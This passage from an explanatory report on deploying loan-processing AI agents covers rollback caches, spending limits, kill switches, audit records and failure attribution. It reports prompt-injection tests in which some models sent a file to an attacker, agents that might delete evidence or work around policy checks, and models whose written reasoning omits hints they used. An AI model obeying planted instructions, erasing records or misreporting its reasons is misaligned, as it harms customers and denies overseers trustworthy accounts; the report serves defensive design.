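Two models sent the file to the attacker in all nine cases and three never did, with no clear pattern by size. The cases were designed to expose the fault, so 25 in 63 is not a rate to expect in ordinary use. The fault occurs only if the session keeps its cache after the rollback. Caches that reuse results only when the new request contains the same text are safe, but nobody outside the commercial providers knows how all of their caches behave.

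The usual remedies did not solve the problem. In five of the models, an instruction to treat rejected content as unreliable reduced failures from 25 of 45 to 14 of 45. The rollback function in LangGraph, a popular tool for building agents, restored the conversation correctly but left the cache unchanged. A bank that runs its own model can rebuild or shorten the cache. For a commercial model whose cache is hidden, Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the whole corrected prompt in a way that avoids the stored results. The payout software should still compare the account with the verified one, because that check does not depend on what the model has retained.

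A rollback must leave some records unchanged. If the harness reset the list of used confirmations or the day's spending total to an earlier state, the agent could reuse a confirmation or spend the same allowance twice. These records belong in a separate store that the agent cannot change.

### Knight Capital and automatic limits

Staging and compensation deal with one task at a time, but a repeated fault can do enormous damage before anyone understands it. On 1 August 2012, a fault in ordinary trading software at Knight Capital, a US broker, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order describes what went wrong.

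According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that, on the eighth server, still activated an old trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares without retesting the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

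Several controls could have reduced the loss:

- Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account passed it.
- The main monitoring screen relied on people to notice a problem. It didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
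- No control compared the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it.
- Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the cause while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven working servers. This activated the old function on those as well.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

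The caps on an agent's payouts therefore have to act without waiting for a person. A spending limit on the total and a rate limit on the number of payments in a given time together restrict how much can leave before somebody intervenes:

largest possible outflow = the smaller of B and r × t × A

Here B is what remains of the day's budget, r is the number of payouts allowed per hour, t is the hours until somebody stops the agent, and A is the largest payout allowed. With $600,000 remaining, three payouts an hour, a two-hour delay and a maximum payout of $40,000, the agent could pay out at most $240,000. Without the rate limit, it could pay out the whole $600,000 in minutes.

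The payment software should subtract each payout from the budget before sending it, and restore the amount only once it knows the payment failed. Knight Capital's position limits did not count outstanding orders. The same mistake would let an agent send 50 payments before the budget showed any of them as spent. All the bank's agents should share one budget, or starting a second agent would double the amount available.

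The software can also compare what goes out with what people approved. Ten confirmations should lead to no more than ten payouts, so an eleventh payout is reason to stop everything. Knight's order system lacked this comparison, which would take very little code.

### Stopping the agent

A stop, like the withdrawal of an approval, has to work outside the conversation. A reliable stop blocks the agent's credential and closes its route to the payment system. It also has to halt any sub-agents, scheduled jobs and automatic retries.

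Staff need to be able to stop one application, one type of action or every agent. If the only option is to halt all lending, they will hesitate. The bank should decide beforehand who may stop the agent and when, and let them do so before they know the cause. A false alarm delays some loans by a few hours, which is usually much less harmful than letting a real fault continue. Restarting should require more evidence than stopping, including a tested explanation of what went wrong.

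Going back to the previous software version during an incident can make things worse, as it did at Knight, where the old code was the faulty part. It is safer to close the payment route first and then test the older version on a copy of the system.

### Queued and half-finished work

When the agent stops, some applications will be partway through. Chen and colleagues wrote rules for Cordon to follow after a crash. Cordon cancels any task that has not started to run. If a command may have run partly, a person has to review it. If validation was under way, Cordon restarts it. Once a task has passed validation, Cordon completes it if the prepared changes and the real records still match, and rolls it back otherwise. Cordon does not repeat an external action that may already have taken effect unless there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

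After a crash, effects that were waiting in the outbox stay there and can go out later. A deliberate stop calls for more caution, because the agent that prepared them may be faulty. For the loan, the bank could use these rules:

| State of the work at the stop | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent is still reading documents | End the run and start again later from the original files |
| A contract is waiting in the outbox | Cancel it and prepare it again after the restart |
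| An officer has confirmed the payout, but the software has not sent it | Keep it on hold and get a new confirmation |
| The software has sent the payout but has no reply | Look it up with the payment provider, and retry only with the original key |
| The money has left, but the loan ledger does not show it | Have staff complete the ledger entry |
| A compensation is half finished | Have staff complete it |

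The cases in the last two rows need a way around the stop. If the stop blocked every write to the ledger, the bank could not record a payment it had already made. Staff therefore need credentials separate from the agent's to finish and correct work.

Stopping the agent also doesn't cancel what the bank owes. If the applicant has accepted the contract, she is entitled to her $40,000 on the agreed date, even if the agent is offline for a week. An officer can make the payment by hand, but should use the idempotency key saved for that payout. Otherwise, after the restart, the agent could find the unfinished task and pay her again.

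## Recording what the agent did

Suppose the borrower falls behind on the $40,000 loan a year after the payout. The bank's auditors ask which income figure the agent used, who approved the payout and which rules applied that day. By then the supplier has replaced the model and the officer remembers little, so the bank can answer only from what it recorded at the time.

### Debugging traces and audit records

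Most agent software can produce a trace, a log of prompts, tool calls and errors that helps developers find faults. Developers may reasonably keep traces for only a sample of runs, change the format between versions and delete everything after a month. An audit record has to convince someone who doubts the bank's version of events, so it needs an entry for every action that matters, the same fields in every entry, and protection against later changes.

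The harness should write these entries because, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The entries should also be kept in a store that the agent cannot change. Otherwise the agent could delete the evidence, either by following a planted instruction or while cleaning up after a failed task.

This protects the record from the agent, but Shah and Kathrotia assume that the harness is sound and that whoever runs the store does not rewrite the record. They also leave two problems open: an attacker might steer the agent onto a route that the harness does not log, or flood the log with events.

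Developers can leave similar gaps by accident. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with a shared component for reporting events. Of its 200 source files, 68 wrote log messages directly instead of using that component, and the framework had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. A bank can look for missing entries by comparing its audit store with the payment system's list of payouts. If the payment system shows 50 payouts and the audit store shows 49, either a payment bypassed the harness or the harness lost an entry.

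### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

| Condition | Auditor's question | How the loan's records could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The log shows a credit pull but not whose report it was |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what circumstances? | The log shows the successful payout request but not two earlier ones that the policy check refused |
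| Checkable policy | Did the action follow the rules? | The log has no field for who proposed the payout |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | The log names a sub-agent but not the officer whose request started the work |
| Trustworthy evidence | Can the auditor rely on the record? | Any database administrator can edit it |

A long log can still fail the first condition. Nian and colleagues separately measure the share of relevant actions that a log includes and the share of necessary fields it keeps for each action. If a log lists all 40 of the agent's tool calls but omits their arguments and results, it scores 100% for actions and close to zero for fields.

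Coverage matters because the same final action can have different histories. In the paper's example, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor then cannot tell whether the agent sent the email normally or worked around the check. Nian and colleagues also describe a problem they have not solved. If the log contains no identity check, the check may not have happened, or the harness may not have recorded it. Entries that mark the start and end of each stage might help tell these cases apart.

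The five conditions correspond to the parts of a verdict: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and how far to trust the evidence. The researchers argue that any sixth condition would either reduce to one of these or, like privacy, restrict how the bank collects evidence. They have no formal proof that the list is complete, but it gives the bank useful questions to ask a supplier.

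### When one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Take the rule "no payout without approval by someone other than the proposer". To check it, an auditor needs to know who proposed the payout, who approved it, which payment the approval covered and whether the approval came first. Suppose the payment and the times are all in the log, but the names vary:

| Proposer in the log | Approver in the log | Result |
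|---|---|---|
| loan-agent-07, acting for Osei | Novak | Complies |
| loan-agent-07, acting for Osei | Osei | Violates |
| Missing | Osei | Undecidable |
| loan-agent-07 only | Osei | Appears to comply |

In the last row, the log leaves out that the agent was acting for Osei, so software would wrongly pass the payment.

Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires. If any field in F is absent from every entry that could help to decide the rule, then

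result(rule, log) = undecidable

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Deciding the rule requires every field in F, and the relevant entries combined still lack one of those fields. Logging more payouts does not help, because the rule remains undecidable for every payout whose entry omits the proposer, even if there are 10,000 of them.

The proposition is slightly too strict for this rule. If a complete log contains no approval, the payout broke the rule no matter who proposed it. But the auditor would have to know that the log was complete.

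A bank can apply the idea before it launches an agent by listing its rules, the fields each rule needs and the fields the harness records. If three of the bank's 20 rules need the proposer's identity and the harness doesn't record it, software can check only 85% of the rules. The method suits rules about recorded facts. A rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer" depends on the meaning of a text, and Nian and colleagues leave rules of that kind for future research.

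### Approvals and times in existing logs

Public logs of agent runs mostly lack the fields needed to check a rule about approval. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed published records from three security benchmarks through software that checks rules about the order of events. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. None of the records had a real timestamp.

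If there are no approvals, a rule such as "no payment without earlier approval" flags every payment. Researchers tested five rules of this kind, which flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the runs with no attack, rising to 79.2% on banking tasks. Staff who received that many false alarms would soon stop reading them.

These are benchmark logs, so they do not show what banks record. Part of the gap also comes from test design. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message at the start, so the user cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, where the user and the agent talk throughout, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the first change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, but that permission existed only as a sentence in the conversation. A bank should give each approval its own entry and reference number, so that software does not have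 to interpret "yes, go ahead".

The log needs timestamps because approvals can expire. Suppose a rule allows the agent to export a customer's data only within 24 hours of consent. A log that shows only the order of events looks the same whether the export happened after 12 hours, which complies, or after 48 hours, which does not. Novak's confirmation of the payout expires at 17:00, so the bank needs the time of the payment to show that the confirmation was still valid.

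The researchers propose recording twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval reference, session, state before, state after and level of trust. They could test the value of only a few. In banking tasks, using the recipient's history to flag only payments to new recipients cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of runs with no attack. It also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0% of successful attacks. The size of the improvement in false alarms is uncertain because only 25 runs had no attack.

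### Detecting changes to the record

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for a stored record:

| Level | Protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1: Append-only | The store does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries | Nothing in the entries themselves would reveal a change |
| 2: Hash-chained | Each entry contains a code computed from the one before | Someone could rewrite the changed entry and every later one |
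| 3: Signed | A digital signature lets outsiders verify the entries | Someone who steals the signing key could sign false entries |

In a hash chain, the harness computes each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

hash(n) = SHA-256(contents(n) + hash(n − 1))

SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes. For the loan payout, with the hashes invented and shortened, part of the chain might be:

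| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | Novak confirms $40,000 to account 55120467 | 7c1e | a93f |
| 319 | Agent requests the payment | a93f | 05d2 |
| 320 | Payment provider accepts it | 05d2 | e6b8 |

If somebody later edits entry 318 to show a different account, recomputing its hash gives, say, 41c7 instead of a93f, which reveals the change. If the person also replaces the stored hash with 41c7, it no longer matches the a93f in entry 319. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite entry 319, then entry 320, and so on to the end of the log.

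Somebody with full control of the store could rewrite the whole chain in seconds. Signatures prevent this if the bank keeps the key elsewhere. The bank can also send the latest hash to its external auditor every hour, which exposes both a rewritten chain and the deletion of entries from the end of the log. Without that hash, the shortened chain would still be consistent. The Agent Flight Recorder, a system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, can publish such hashes on a public ledger.

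Hashes and signatures don't make an entry accurate. If the harness records the wrong account, the chain preserves that error. Signing an old log also doesn't reveal earlier changes, so the protection has to start with the first entry.

### How common the gaps are and what recording costs

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects as evidence that agent software is not ready for audits. The scan produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them as critical, and 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

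That is plausible, but the scan did not measure any of the five conditions directly. Its raw count may also be too high. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, the personal assistant, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of the six projects came from academic research, so the result is weak evidence about the systems inside banks.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a gateway that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed, hash-chained record of the decisions. Over 1,000 calls, the gateway added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These figures cover intercepting the call, sending it to the gateway, scanning it and checking the policy, but not any time spent waiting for a person. The test ran on a local deployment, and a gateway in another data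 centre would take longer. However, a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason for a bank to skip these checks.

AEGIS records which program made a call but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it, so it does not fully meet the condition on responsibility. The research group that proposed the five conditions also produced the scanner and the gateway, and it has not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent.

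### Recording how information moves

A log of tool calls would show that the agent requested a payment to account 20938114. It would not show that the number came from the accountant's email, passed through a summary and ended up in a memory note. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose an entry each time the harness moves information from one place to another:

| What happens | What the harness records | Example from the loan |
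|---|---|---|
| Data enters the prompt | Source, trust and confidentiality labels, hash of the text, and the tool call that fetched it | The accountant's email, untrusted |
| The harness summarises the history | Which identifiers and instructions it kept or dropped, with a link to the full transcript | It dropped "send nothing until the officer has phoned" |
| A note goes into memory | Source, writer, authority behind the claim, and any verification | Account 20938114, from the email, unverified |
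| The agent acts | Tool, arguments and their sources, access rights, approval and how often the agent has used it, and time | A payout request that relies on the note |
| The harness rolls back | Which versions of the records, transcript and memory it restored, whether the model's server cleared its cache, and which effects had already gone out | The loan record is back to normal, but the note is still in memory |

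The design covers three other transfers. When the harness assembles a prompt, it records hashes of the instruction files, tool descriptions and memories it loads. When it merges memory notes, it records which ones it replaced. When an agent delegates work, the harness records the task, data and access rights that the agent passes on.

Each item has an identifier that later entries repeat, so an auditor can trace the account number from the payment request back to the email. Ordinary software can do most of the checks, such as comparing the identifiers before and after a summary. Checking whether a reworded instruction still means the same thing takes a second model, which can make mistakes, so the harness should also store that model's prompt and answer.

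The entries are small, averaging 524 bytes in the researchers' tests of their own software, and each typically took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds to write. A lender with 50 applications a week and 100 transfers per application would produce about 2.6 megabytes of entries each week. The full documents and prompts take up much more space.

### Tests with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 multi-step runs, half of them normal and half with a planted fault. There were six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each: injected instructions with a fake source, instructions lost in summaries, memories that gained authority, approvals reused after a rollback, rollbacks that left the server's cache in place, and sub-agents that broke limits on their rights or data. The researchers compared their records with a log of tool calls and with a trace in OpenTelemetry, a widely used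 format:

| Record | Faulty runs detected | False alarms in normal runs | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| State transfers, checked by ordinary software | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with model checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry trace caused false alarms because it held no lasting record of approvals, so properly approved actions looked unauthorised. Ordinary software missed only summaries that had lost a paraphrased instruction. Removing information about sources did the most to reduce the share of faults traced to the right step, which fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approval and cache references reduced it to 65.0%.

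The researchers chose both the faults and the fields, so a score near 100% is less impressive than it looks. Real failures will include kinds nobody planned for. The 120 normal runs produced no false alarms, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%. A bank still has good reason to record more than tool calls, because several of the faults in this comparison happen between calls.

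### A sample record for the payout

The harness should write one entry before it sends the payment and another when the reply arrives. If it waited for the reply, a crash in between could leave a payment with no record. The payment software should also refuse to send money when the audit store is unavailable. For the $40,000 payout, the second entry might be:

```
entry:           320, result of the request in entry 319
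time:            5 March 2026, 14:12:09 UTC
session:         S-8842, step 61
application:     LN-20931, applicant 4471
agent:           loan-agent-07
acting for:      loan officer M. Osei
model:           lender-model-4.2, build 2026-02-10
harness:         version 3.8.1
prompt hash:     c41e...90b7, full text in the prompt store
action:          pay_out
arguments:       $40,000 to account 55120467
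payment key:     LN-20931-payout
data sources:    signed contract, hash 8d02...17fa, trusted
                 identity result, hash 2b96...e03c, trusted
                 verified account, hash f7a1...5d48, trusted
credit decision: entry 287, with income figures and page locations
access grant:    LN-20931-payment, expires 15:00
policy version:  payout rules 14, in force from 2 February 2026
checks passed:   account matches; no hold; identity check valid;
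                 approver is neither the agent nor Osei
approval:        LN-20931-payout, D. Novak, confirmed 14:10,
                 expires 17:00, use 1 of 1
state before:    approved, $0 paid out
state after:     paid out, $40,000
result:          accepted, provider reference PX-77120
previous hash:   05d2...
entry hash:      e6b8...
signature:       audit key 3, 91bc...
```

The prompt hash is useful only if the bank also keeps the prompt, because nobody can recover the text from the hash. The hash shows that the stored prompt is the one the model received. The policy version matters because the bank may have changed its payout rules by the time anyone reviews the decision. A bank that uses a hosted model may have to rely on the version name its supplier reports.

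The payout entry contains no income figure because the payment software did not use one. Entry 287 records the $8,500 and where it appears on the bank statement.

### Privacy, access and retention

Complete records conflict with the applicant's privacy. The agent's prompts may contain her bank statements, tax return and passport number, and a bank that stores every prompt could keep dozens of copies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption and selective recording as possible remedies, but do not establish which would leave a record good enough for an audit.

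Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping identifiers, hashes and labels in the hash-chained entries and putting the full text in a separate store with encryption or restricted access. For short identifiers, the bank needs a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret. With an ordinary hash, somebody could hash all 100 million eight-digit account numbers and find the one that matches. The sample entry shows the account number for readability, but a keyed hash could replace it.

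Dividing the record also makes deletion possible. Removing an entry would break the chain, but the bank can delete the separate text, or the key that decrypts it, and leave the entry in place. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that a document existed. Nobody can check what the document contained, however, so the bank should not delete the text while a dispute is likely. Shah and Kathrotia add that the bank must keep any conversation that led to a memory note for as long as it keeps the note.

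Redaction works best when the harness writes the record. The harness might replace the passport number with a keyed hash and keep the income figure. Screenshots are harder to redact because an auditor needs the image. The bank can store only the relevant part of the screen, or black out personal details before saving the image.

Access to the stored records should depend on a person's job. A developer investigating a timeout rarely needs the applicant's name, but a fraud investigator usually does. The bank should log each time somebody opens the full text. It should also keep the agent from searching the store, or one applicant's documents could end up in another's prompt. The list of fields that each rule needs can also help the bank decide what to keep, since it has little reason to store a field that no rule, law or foreseeable dispute requires.

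### Legal duties to keep records

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply to lenders yet. Article 12 will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 will require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks will keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

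These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new date for systems that assess creditworthiness as 2 December 2027 and advises companies not to count on another extension.

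This category excludes companies' loan applications, but a sole trader is an individual, so an agent that assesses a sole trader's application could fall within it. According to The Legal 500, systems in use before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Few banks will run an agent for long without changing its model or tools, so this exemption is a weak reason to omit logs.

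Existing financial rules already require banks to keep many of the same facts:

| Rule | What the lender keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, on fair lending | A business's credit application and the recorded information used to evaluate it | 12 months after notice of the decision; often 60 days if the business has revenue above $1 million |
| US Bank Secrecy Act rules, on loans above $10,000 not secured by real estate | The borrower's name and address, and the loan's amount, purpose and date | Five years |
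| US customer identification rules | The customer's identifying information | Five years after the account closes |
| EU anti-money-laundering law | Identity evidence and transaction records | Five years after the relationship ends |

None of these rules was written with agents in mind, but Regulation B's "recorded information" probably includes the figures an agent extracts from a bank statement.

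The minimum retention periods may be too short to protect the bank. An applicant in the US can sue over credit discrimination for up to five years after the violation, so a bank that deletes the agent's records after 12 months may be unable to defend a fair refusal. However, when the retention period under EU anti-money-laundering law ends, the bank must delete the personal data unless other law allows it to keep them. The bank therefore needs a separate deletion date for each type of record.

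## Reconstructing a decision and explaining it

Suppose the $40,000 application comes from a sole trader who owns a bakery, and the bank refuses it. The refusal letter says only that the business did not meet the bank's lending criteria. The owner replies that the bakery earns enough to repay the loan and asks the bank to look again. The bank has to find out what caused the refusal and whether it was a mistake, then decide what to tell her.

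### Working back from the refusal

The investigation has six steps:

1. Preserve the records. Pause any scheduled deletion for this application, and copy the audit entries, prompts, documents, memory notes and policy text. If the supplier plans to retire the model version, ask for continued access, because later tests will need it.
2. Confirm the actual effect. Look for the refusal in the loan system and for the letter in the document system.
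3. Trace the decision back to its sources. Find the figure behind the refusal and follow its identifiers to the original document.
4. Compare each step with the policy in force that day.
5. Find the first departure from policy that led to the refusal.
6. Assign responsibility among the model, the harness, the data, the reviewer and the institution.

Checking the loan system as well as the agent's log matters because the log alone can miss a failed write. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) presents Sauron, a checker that compares the record of a run with the final state of the systems involved. The researchers planted faults in personal-assistant runs, including writes that silently failed. When tested on those failed writes, two other checkers that could read the full record flagged more clean runs than faulty ones. Sauron caught every failed write without a false alarm.

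In the bakery's case, the loan system confirms the refusal. It followed from debt payments of 43% of income, based on an income of $8,500 a month, but the bank statement shows $12,000. The agent had left out $3,500 a month in deposits because it mistook them for transfers from the owner's other account. The statement labels them "HARBOUR ST BAKERY CARD SALES", but the harness cut every description to 18 characters, so the stored prompt contains only "HARBOUR ST BAKERY".

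| Step | What the records show | Rule in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15: the harness adds the transactions to the prompt | Descriptions cut to 18 characters | Pass on full descriptions | Departure |
| 22: the agent works out income | $3,500 a month excluded as transfers | Exclude transfers between the owner's accounts | Right rule, wrong facts |
| 23: software tests affordability | $3,691 / $8,500 = 43% | Refuse above 35% | Complies |
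| 31: an officer confirms the refusal | She never opened the statement | Compare income with the statement | Departure |
| 33: the agent sends the letter | "Did not meet our lending criteria" | Give specific reasons | Departure |

With the correct income, the payments come to 31% and the application passes. If the bank has since raised its cap to 45%, an investigator who used the new cap would wrongly blame step 23.

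### The first departure and the decisive step

A run may include mistakes that did no harm. If the agent also pulled the credit report before the identity check finished, it broke a rule early on, but that did not cause the refusal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the origin of a failure as the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. A step is decisive if correcting it would have avoided the failure.

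Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a way to identify it. Replace the mistake at step t with a correct action, leave the earlier steps unchanged and let the later ones follow from the correction. If several corrections would each have turned failure into success, the earliest counts:

decisive step = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

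For the bakery, correcting either step 15 or step 31 would have prevented the refusal, so the formula selects step 15. The bank should start its repairs there, but it also needs to ask why the officer missed the error during review.

### Assigning responsibility

The same wrong income figure could have come from several places, and the records need to distinguish them:

| Possible source | What the records would show |
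|---|---|
| Model | The prompt said "CARD SALES", but the agent still excluded the payments |
| Harness | The statement said "CARD SALES", but the prompt did not |
| Data | The statement itself had a shortened description |
| Reviewer | The officer had the statement and enough time, but did not compare the figures |
| Institution | Nobody had tested long descriptions, or officers had two minutes per case |

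Here the harness introduced the error. Whether the officer is also at fault depends on her workload and on what the screen showed her. If she had two minutes for each case, whoever set that pace is mostly responsible for the missed check. The bank should also search for other applicants with descriptions longer than 18 characters, because the same fault may have affected them.

Shah and Kathrotia point out that finding the faulty component doesn't settle who is legally or organisationally responsible. They cite a theoretical analysis of teams of people and agents. In that analysis, once a team's combined autonomy passes a threshold and its members' actions feed back on one another, no rule for dividing responsibility can meet four basic accountability requirements at once. A bank can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who answers for each component.

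### How well software finds the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models then tried the same task by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

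Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It identified the right step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs and the right agent in 72.3%. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, a later step left one film out of a comparison, and the final answer repeated the wrong count. DeFA correctly identified the comparison as the source of the error. The bakery's missing card sales would need the same kind of tracing.

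Failures may be harder to attribute in longer runs from more complex systems. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% on the 126 Who&When runs from automatically generated systems but 32.8% on the other 58, which came from a hand-built system and sometimes exceeded 100 steps.

Scores are also much higher when researchers plant the errors. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, train a small model to rank the steps of a failed run by their wording. They tested it on Who&When Pro, which contains planted errors, and on TraceElephant, a collection of failures that occurred naturally:

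| Method | Test | Kind of error | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three initial methods | Who&When | Natural | 14.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When | Natural | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, 300 runs | Planted | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs | Planted | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant, 218 runs | Natural | 27.1% |

A bank should therefore discount a supplier's accuracy figure if it comes from planted errors.

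*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares published results with rules that ignore the contents of the run. On the automatically generated part of Who&When, always blaming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. Published methods are right 12.5% to 51.6% of the time, so some low scores reflect no skill, but the best methods clearly do more than guess.

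Naagarajan and Streif also found that many failures have no single decisive step. They replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by a small Llama model and looked for an action that had made the goal unreachable. Only 66 runs (11%) contained one. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. With GPT-4.1 on newer tasks, 63% of failed retail runs and 87% of failed telecom runs contained such an action. Similarly, a loan agent that refuses an application instead of asking for a missing statement may have made no wrong entry before the refusal.

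TRAIL, another benchmark, tests whether a checker can find every error in a run instead of one responsible step. It contains 148 runs with 841 labelled errors in 21 categories. In general assistant tasks, Sauron, using GPT-5.6 Sol, located 73% of the errors and got both the location and the category right for 44%, while a single reading by the same model located 55%. In coding tasks, Sauron located 43% and got both right for 10%, while a single reading located 21%. The location scores are the share of real errors found and do not count false alarms.

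None of these benchmarks covers lending. On current results, software can suggest where an investigator should look first, but it is too unreliable to assign blame. In 72% of Who&When runs, the step DeFA picked was within three steps of the labelled one, so the steps around its pick are worth reading. Shah and Kathrotia's tests with planted faults suggest that better records may help more than a better method.

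### LEDGER's graphs of claims and evidence

A loan officer investigating a complaint usually starts with a claim, such as "the bakery cannot afford the loan", and wants to see what supports it. LEDGER, which Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built for coding and data-analysis agents, arranges a run's records for this kind of search. It has three layers:

- Trace records are the original messages, tool calls and results.
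- Evidence nodes group related records, such as a command and its output, or represent an object such as a file or table.
- Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data, checking a result or making a claim.

Each link between nodes has one of six labels: "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked by" or "supports". For the bakery, the affordability result would support the refusal, and the calculation would use the list of transactions. If no "checked by" link led from the income figure to a comparison with the statement, the officer could see that the check was missing.

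In one of two trials described by Kim and colleagues, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library and ran its tests successfully. It then noticed that the function mishandled missing locations, fixed the problem and ran more tests. In its final message, the agent reported one successful test run, while the graph showed which test covered which part of the function. An officer could use the same kind of graph to see whether "income verified" refers to the total or only to the applicant's name.

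The trials did not measure whether LEDGER makes reviewers faster or more accurate. A model creates the groups and links and can get them wrong, so the screen lets the reviewer open the original records. A bank could avoid some of this guesswork by using the identifiers its harness already records.

Anyone reading the links also needs to keep in mind the distinction Wang and colleagues draw between influence and support. The shortened description influenced the refusal, but it was not evidence that the deposits were transfers.

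### When the records are missing

Part of a log may be lost, or a supplier may hold it. Nian and colleagues experimented with implicit execution tracing, which hides a signature in each agent's text by slightly shifting the agent's word choices according to a secret key as it writes. An auditor with the keys can later look for these signatures and estimate which agent wrote each passage, even if the names and logs are gone.

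In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, its score for naming agents was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Scores in that range are too low for a bank to use as a basis for holding anyone responsible.

The bank must also have turned the method on before the dispute, and a supplier of hosted models may not allow it. Even when it works, it identifies only who wrote the text. It might show that a particular sub-agent wrote the income paragraph in the bakery's file, but it could not show that the harness had shortened the descriptions, who approved the refusal or whether anyone had altered the log.

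Records in other systems are often more useful. The credit bureau has the time of the inquiry, the email service has the letter, and the loan system has the officer's login. If the cause is still unclear, the bank should tell the applicant so and have an officer decide the application again from the original documents.

### What happened, what mattered and what the model said

An explanation of the refusal can answer three different questions, each with its own evidence:

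| Question | Evidence | Answer for the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The bank's records | The bank counted $8,500 a month and refused at 43% |
| What would have changed the outcome? | Recalculations and tests with one input altered | Counting the card sales |
| What reason did the model give? | The agent's note on the file | "Limited trading history and weak cash flow" |

The agent's note records what the model wrote, but it cannot show whether trading history affected the refusal.

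Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether that reasoning shows what led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment that biased multiple-choice questions by reordering the options. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option but never mentioned the order in their reasoning. When the bias favoured a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

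Those models are old, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are more faithful. But reasoning models still leave out a great deal. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that placed six kinds of hint in prompts. Models that used a hint disclosed it in well under 20% of cases.

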